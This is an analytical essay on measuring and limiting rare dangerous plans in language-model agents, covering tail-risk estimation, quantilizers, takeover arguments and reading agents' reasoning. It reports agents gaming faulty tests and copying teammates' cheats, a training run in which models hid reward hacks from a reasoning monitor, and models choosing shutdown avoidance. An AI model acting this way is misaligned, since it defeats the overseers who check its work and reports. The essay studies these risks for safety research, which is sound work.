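A common kind of plan will often be chosen because it is common. To measure the selector's preference, the engineer can compare how often it chooses each kind with how often a random pick from the same candidates would. The random rate is the kind's share of the candidates at each turn, averaged over all turns. In the table, the selector puts E first eight times as often as a random pick would, and A 1.65 times as often. Bhandari and colleagues measured their selectors' preference for edits and tests in this way.

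The comparison has to use the same turns for both rates. Agents tend to run tests late in a task, so comparing late selections with candidates from the whole run would suggest a preference for tests even if the selector chose at random.

To test whether a selector's preference is useful, the engineer can rerun the agent with the selector's scores shuffled among the candidates at each turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar control in training. Its method scores each step of an attempt to decide how far training should rely on feedback about that step rather than on the outcome of the whole attempt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with these scores succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the steps of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%. The main result comes from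 a single training run, so some of the gap may be chance.

### How often two candidates disagree

The same paper estimates *disagreement*, the probability that two independent draws from the same history lead to different actions. If n_u of the n draws lead to action u, the estimate is

D = 1 − Σ n_u(n_u − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose the toy agent's eight candidates are five copies of A, two of B and one of C. Then

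D = 1 − (5 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (8 × 7) = 1 − 22/56 = 0.61

Equivalently, 17 of the 28 possible pairs disagree. The toy agent's true disagreement is 0.54, so one set of eight gives only a rough estimate. An engineer should average over many turns. If all eight replies were worded differently, grouping them by wording would give a disagreement of 1, even if their effects were identical.

A simpler formula, 1 − Σ(n_u/n)², gives 0.53 for these candidates. It is too low on average because it also compares each draw with itself. Neither formula suits a list of options the model wrote in one reply, since those options aren't independent draws.

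The researchers measured disagreement at 64 points in ALFWorld attempts, two from each of 32 tasks, by drawing 32 fresh replies at each point. At 41 of the points, all the replies led to the same action. Disagreement averaged 0.18 at the point in each task where the model's original reply was less probable per token, and 0.10 at the other point. A scaffold with access to token probabilities could therefore use them to judge where extra candidates are likely to differ.

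Different actions don't necessarily lead to different results. When the researchers continued the attempts from the sampled actions, they found no clear evidence that the choice of action mattered more at points with higher disagreement. Finding where selection is worthwhile therefore requires measuring outcomes as well as disagreement.

Rare plans also have almost no effect on disagreement. If the toy agent stopped proposing E and proposed A instead, its disagreement would fall only from 0.543 to 0.542.

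### Plans that never appear

The coverage formula also gives a limit for plans that never appear. Setting the chance of no appearances in m draws, (1 − p)ᵐ, to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/m

A kind that never appears in m independent draws has a probability below about 3/m, with 95% confidence. At each of the 41 points with no disagreement, the chance of some other action could still have been as high as about 9%.

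If a plan never appears in 3,000 draws, its probability per draw could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. An agent that takes a million turns with eight candidates each makes eight million draws, so it could generate the plan up to about 8,000 times. If the selector always prefers the plan, the agent will execute it nearly every time it appears. To be 95% confident that the expected number of appearances in eight million draws is below one, an engineer would need to see about 24 million draws without the plan.

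The bound also assumes the labels are correct. If the labelling method detects only half of the attempts to change a test, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 16,000 appearances.

### Draws from the same task

Draws from the same task are often correlated, which weakens the bound. Suppose the 3,000 draws come from 100 tasks, with 30 draws each. Suppose also that the test is wrong in 2% of all tasks, and that the generator proposes changing it on half of its draws for those tasks and never for others. The overall rate is then 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound, yet there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 tasks has a wrong test and the plan never appears.

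A common correction replaces m with an effective number of draws,

m / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

where b is the number of draws per task and ρ is the correlation between two draws from the same task. With 30 draws per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 draws are worth about 770, and the limit rises to 0.4%. But nobody can estimate ρ for a plan that has never appeared. The safe choice is to count each task once, which gives a limit of 3/100, or 3%. One draw from each of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would bring it back to 0.1%.

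For plans that appear, the engineer can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, as the ALFWorld researchers did. This doesn't work for a plan that never appears, because it won't appear in any resample either.

Thousands of draws from one prompt may reveal little about a slightly different one, because even small changes in wording can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million replies, but 19% of the time with the most effective rewording.

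### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

The 3/m bound depends only on the number of draws without the plan, although the plan may have been much more likely after some histories than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences. They estimate the probability of a behaviour separately for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the highest estimates to the highest probability expected among many more prompts.

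Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

and estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

Suppose an engineer estimates the toy agent's chance of proposing plan E in 1,000 different histories. One history in a hundred has a chance above one in a million, and one in a thousand has a chance above one in 10,000. As n rises tenfold, −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecasts are:

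| Number of histories | −log₁₀ Q | Highest expected chance of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some errors were very large.

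In another test, closer to an agent's choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned action. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful. Because both actions were already written out, the test measures how a model selects actions more than which actions it would propose.

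A forecast that depends on ten prompts can change a lot with a different test set. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that may fail when an agent gets a new tool or a new selector. The tests covered increases of up to about a thousandfold, so a forecast from 1,000 histories to a billion would go far beyond them.

The small probabilities are themselves hard to estimate. For most of the requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses every other wording. The equivalent for an agent would be to calculate the probability of one exact command, which would miss the many others that have the same effect.

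### Estimating rare plans with fewer draws

Angell and colleagues address this problem with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average over all sampled replies of

h × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

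Suppose an altered toy agent proposes E 20% of the time instead of 0.1%. Among 500 draws, about 100 will be E. Each has an average weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the estimate of the original agent's rate is 100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.1%. With the original agent, 500 draws would usually include no E at all.

The researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They used such estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen prompts, with good results. However, they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both the test set and the "unseen" set. Forecasting risk on entirely new requests would probably be harder.

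This form of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning. Over a long agent run, the correction multiplies many probability ratios, which could make the estimate very unstable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate individual rare events and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

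*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behavior using only a model's replies. The method finds the prompts with the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds in turn, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long replies.

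The method generates its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also works only for behaviours that vary by degree, such as length. To apply it to plan E, an engineer would first have to define what counts as partway to changing a test.

### What the written reasoning adds

Written reasoning can contain plans that never become candidates, and may show why the generator proposed an action. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor reading a model's reasoning can detect reward hacking far better than one reading only its actions and outputs. Researchers should therefore log the reasoning, but count the plans in it separately from candidates.

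The absence of a plan from the reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

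If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 in its reasoning, and about 80 of the 126. A monitor that relied only on the reasoning would report a 10% fall in hacking, although hacking had risen by 26%.

An engineer can check how informative the reasoning is by labelling the actions with the reasoning hidden, then calculating the share of known test changes that the reasoning mentions. This share can change with training, so the engineer should measure it again after every model update. The share won't cover bad actions that the labelling missed.

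A selector's stated reasons need a similar check. If a judge's output gives "it runs the program" as the reason for choosing a command, the engineer can remove the part of the command that runs the program and have the judge score it again. If the score barely changes, the stated reason probably had little to do with the choice.

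## Whether human-like proposals keep dangerous plans out

People seldom write plans for disabling their supervisors or taking over other people's computers, so a model trained mostly on human text should seldom propose them. It is less clear whether such plans stay rare among an agent's actions, because that depends on how strongly developers select for success and on what the agent reads while it works.

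### The random-plan argument

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. The person drawing it knows only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (simulating a human brain on a computer). Bensinger argued that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone.

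The argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some steps help with almost any goal. Taking over every computer on Earth gives a project more computing power than renting a few, and leaving nobody able to switch the machines off makes an interruption less likely. Such steps should therefore be common among plans that succeed at very hard goals, even if nobody wishes people harm, which is why Bensinger places the danger "in the task itself".

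Bensinger's further premise is that machine learning is producing systems whose plans will resemble random successful plans more than human ones, even though he doesn't expect developers to draw plans at random. He doesn't think training on human text prevents this resemblance, because a system can predict people well without working the way people do.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner replies that facts about the set of possible plans cannot support the conclusion on their own. Saying that most successful plans are dangerous requires choosing a probability distribution over plans. One choice is to weight plans by length and discard those that fail, but an AI averse to lying would produce a different distribution. Turner uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. In a language-model agent, that includes both the generator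 and the selector.

Turner accepts that the *alignment tax*, the drop in an agent's chance of success when it restricts itself to safe plans, depends on the world. If no safe plan can work, any serious attempt is dangerous, whoever makes it. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes only from how the AI chooses. In between, how the AI chooses determines whether it keeps to safe plans despite the lower chance of success.

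A commenter on Turner's post answers with an analogy. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open door, and someone closes it. Almost no arrangement of the particles has more than 55% of them on the left, which is a good explanation of why the person won't trap that many there. With only 10,000 particles, the chance is below one in 10²². The explanation is still good even though, in principle, a device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could trap that many.

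The commenter leaves open whether AI is like the gas, but argues that showing a safer distribution to be possible doesn't show that developers will get one. Turner allows that a weaker claim might hold, namely that optimising hard for success may by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. The two sides are closer than they first appear, and the remaining question is which distributions real training and selection produce.

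### What a text prior changes, and what success restores

Bayes' rule separates the two influences. Among plans that succeed,

odds of dangerous to safe = odds among proposed plans × (success rate of dangerous plans / success rate of safe plans)

A text prior makes dangerous plans rare among those proposed, but when the goal is hard, they can succeed far more often than safe plans. Suppose one proposed plan in a million is dangerous. The success rates below are invented.

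| Task | Safe plans that succeed | Dangerous plans that succeed | Dangerous share of successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 90% | 0.00015% |
| Hard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| Extremely hard | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 99% |

In the last row, almost every successful plan is dangerous even though almost all the proposals are human-like and harmless. Bensinger's conclusion can therefore hold for human-like plans as well as random ones, if dangerous steps raise the chance of success enough. Nobody has measured the ratio of success rates with and without such steps for a real task of this difficulty. It may be close to one for proving a theorem, and much higher for a project that many people would try to stop.

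The calculation also assumes that something discards the failures, leaving a random draw among successful plans. In the last row, only about one draw in ten million succeeds. An agent that keeps the best of eight draws would nearly always execute a safe plan that fails, and by the n-fold bound, it would execute a dangerous one at most eight times in a million.

Selecting among candidates at every turn can multiply the odds of a dangerous plan at each step, and reinforcement learning changes the generator itself by rewarding success over millions of attempts. A prior learned from human text therefore protects well when selection is light and the task is one people often complete, but much less once developers have trained or searched until the agent succeeds at something that human plans almost never achieve.

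### Quantilizers: a limit on selection

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that limits the pressure in advance. A *quantilizer* takes a distribution of actions that its designer trusts, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. An AI told to reduce cancer rates might score well by increasing deaths from another disease. People would almost never do that, so a quantilizer is less likely to do it than a system that maximises its score.

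The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything below the top fraction and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again. Scaling multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

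expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, which is the main attraction of the method.

The toy agent can illustrate the limit. Suppose its generator is the trusted distribution, the selector wrongly ranks plan E (change the test) first, and E does damage worth 1,000 while the other plans do none.

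| Fraction q | Chance of plan E | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1/100 | 10% | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The damage reaches the limit in every row because the selector prefers the most harmful plan. With a better selector, it would be lower.

Because of the n-fold bound, best-of-n offers the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but the quantilizer picks better actions on average. If no two actions tie, picking from the top eighth gives an action at the 93.75th percentile on average, while best-of-8 averages the 88.9th. According to MIRI, no other rule with the same cost guarantee has higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold even if only one action has a cost, so no such rule can raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer raises the probability of all the best actions by exactly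 that factor, whereas best-of-n comes close to it only for the very top actions. However, the quantilizer needs many more draws.

Both guarantees are relative, so they are only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose that distribution gives a one-in-a-billion probability to an action that would kill all eight billion people. That action adds eight expected deaths per decision, and with q = 1/100 the guaranteed limit on expected deaths from it is 800. A comment on Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) makes the general point that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper bound. Jermyn doubts that useful bounds exist.

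MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when they choose repeatedly or when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or extremely bad consequences. With repeated choices, as in turn-level selection, each choice can multiply the expected harm again. In the second case, the harms and benefits may cancel out in the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

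### Why the gain may be small

Jermyn considers the most obvious way to build a quantilizer today, which is to train a model on human text, prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task, sample several answers and keep one of the best. He objects that the limit on harm also limits usefulness. The formula above still holds if "solves the problem" replaces the cost, so with q = 1/100, a plan that the model proposes once in a billion draws can succeed at most once in ten million times. A model that samples once is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Making either more likely requires moving away from the distribution that made the model trustworthy.

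Sampling also takes a lot of computation for the amount of selection it provides. Reaching the top fraction q of proposals takes roughly 1/q draws and supplies log₂(1/q) bits of selection. A hundred draws give about 6.6 bits, and a million give only about 20. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to use the computation for a larger model or longer training.

An easier way to get stronger plans is to prompt the model to imitate "a good and extremely capable person". This changes the distribution the plans are sampled from, so a guarantee stated relative to ordinary people no longer applies. Suppose one in a million plans from ordinary well-meaning people would be catastrophic, compared with one in 10,000 from the exceptional people the model imitates. With q = 1/100, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

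Jermyn gives the example of a model imitating a gifted biologist whose useful invention also happens to make engineered pandemics easier. With more sampling, the model may imitate biologists more capable than any likely to exist. It may even imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, since such an AI could also have written the text.

One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of AI when the training data really is safe and light filtering is enough, not to make generative models safer. The commenter also thinks unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety. That seems right for current agents, because their generators have had so much training beyond imitation that few of them can be called "trusted".

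Another commenter suggests feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that the work it produces when imitating a pretty good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn isn't reassured, because a continuous path could lead from a typical human to a dangerous model. He has reason to worry, because the effect of selection compounds. If each round keeps the best half of the outputs and the model learns the result exactly, a plan can become twice as likely each round, and about a million times as likely after twenty rounds.

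### Plans that people can read

Even if dangerous proposals occur, someone may be able to catch them. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents are safer than earlier kinds of AI because they store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. People can then predict what the agents will do using *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by what someone wants and believes.

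Older systems trained only by reward sometimes learned behavior their designers did not intend. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. An agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys for their own sake. A user can tell a language agent to stack the bricks or open the chests, and its model already has the common sense to interpret the request. If the agent plans something harmful anyway, an overseer can read the plan and stop the agent.

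Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attach numbers to this. They start from four probabilities by Joe Carlsmith, all conditional on the development of artificial general intelligence, and each conditional on the ones before it:

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
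| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions illustrate what the two philosophers mean by "very substantially" and "moderately". They aren't measurements, so the final row shows how much the conclusion depends on those words.

One objection the paper answers is that the language model might develop its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's readable memory. The first point no longer fits common practice, because current scaffolds list the available tools in the prompt and developers train models on agent tasks with rewards. That training also brings back the problem of rewarding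 the wrong thing.

Another objection is that written reasoning can be unfaithful. In earlier experiments, models given a biased prompt, such as one that hinted at an answer, sometimes justified that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that language agents wouldn't get biased prompts, and report that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent's history is part of its prompt, and nobody checks every command output or colleague's message in it for bias. Training can also teach a model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, as the Google run with a misplaced penalty suggests.

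They concede more about unfamiliar situations. In their example, an agent mining the seabed out of contact with people meets an intelligent new form of life that the mining harms. They say the agent might well carry on, but so might a human, and the agent would probably still write down its reasons. They also accept that if agents trained by reinforcement learning perform better, funding will go to those instead. Developers have largely combined the two approaches, so agents still write readable plans but also undergo the training that the paper sought to avoid.

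One safeguard they propose is to act only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Requiring agreement makes rare plans less likely to be carried out, which is the opposite of best-of-n's effect. Ten independent draws from the toy agent would all be plan E once in 10³⁰ decisions. They would all be plan A (fix the bug) only 0.6% of the time, so the agent would hardly ever act. The safeguard also fails if something in the shared history makes a bad plan common.

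### When a rare plan becomes common

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

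Vaid then put the agents in teams with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In that experiment, live teammates produced the file, so agents with easily cheated problems may have been more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Other experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the file's contents. In one, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats, with 78 agents per condition:

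| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for team agents is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. In a separate test with an empty file, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it.

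The file may influence agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed, by showing them how to do it, or both. Apparent permission clearly matters, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still high, and 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Showing single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, with no mention of a team, also raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejecting a bad plan therefore doesn't remove its influence if other agents can still read the rejected code.

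Honest messages reduced cheating, especially when they came early. After a teammate warned them in the chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the file didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the file had already labelled it accepted.

These results have clear limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit carried over to new problems in some settings but not in others. After an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. A fresh agent that received only the first one's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, where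 a planted cheat spread to 30% of agents on one problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Special-casing a test is also a small offence, and the experiments don't show that agents would copy a plan to seize power.

The probability that a generator proposes a plan depends on the history it has seen. Across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119. The guarantees for best-of-n and quantilizers multiply whatever probability the generator gives a plan at that moment, so a low rate measured on isolated agents may not be the right starting point. There is no reason to expect the same factor for every plan or model, but if it applied to the toy agent's plan E, one draw in nine or ten would propose changing the test, instead of one in a thousand. A best-of-8 selector that preferred E would then execute it 59% of the time, up from 0.8%, with no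 change to the model or the selector.
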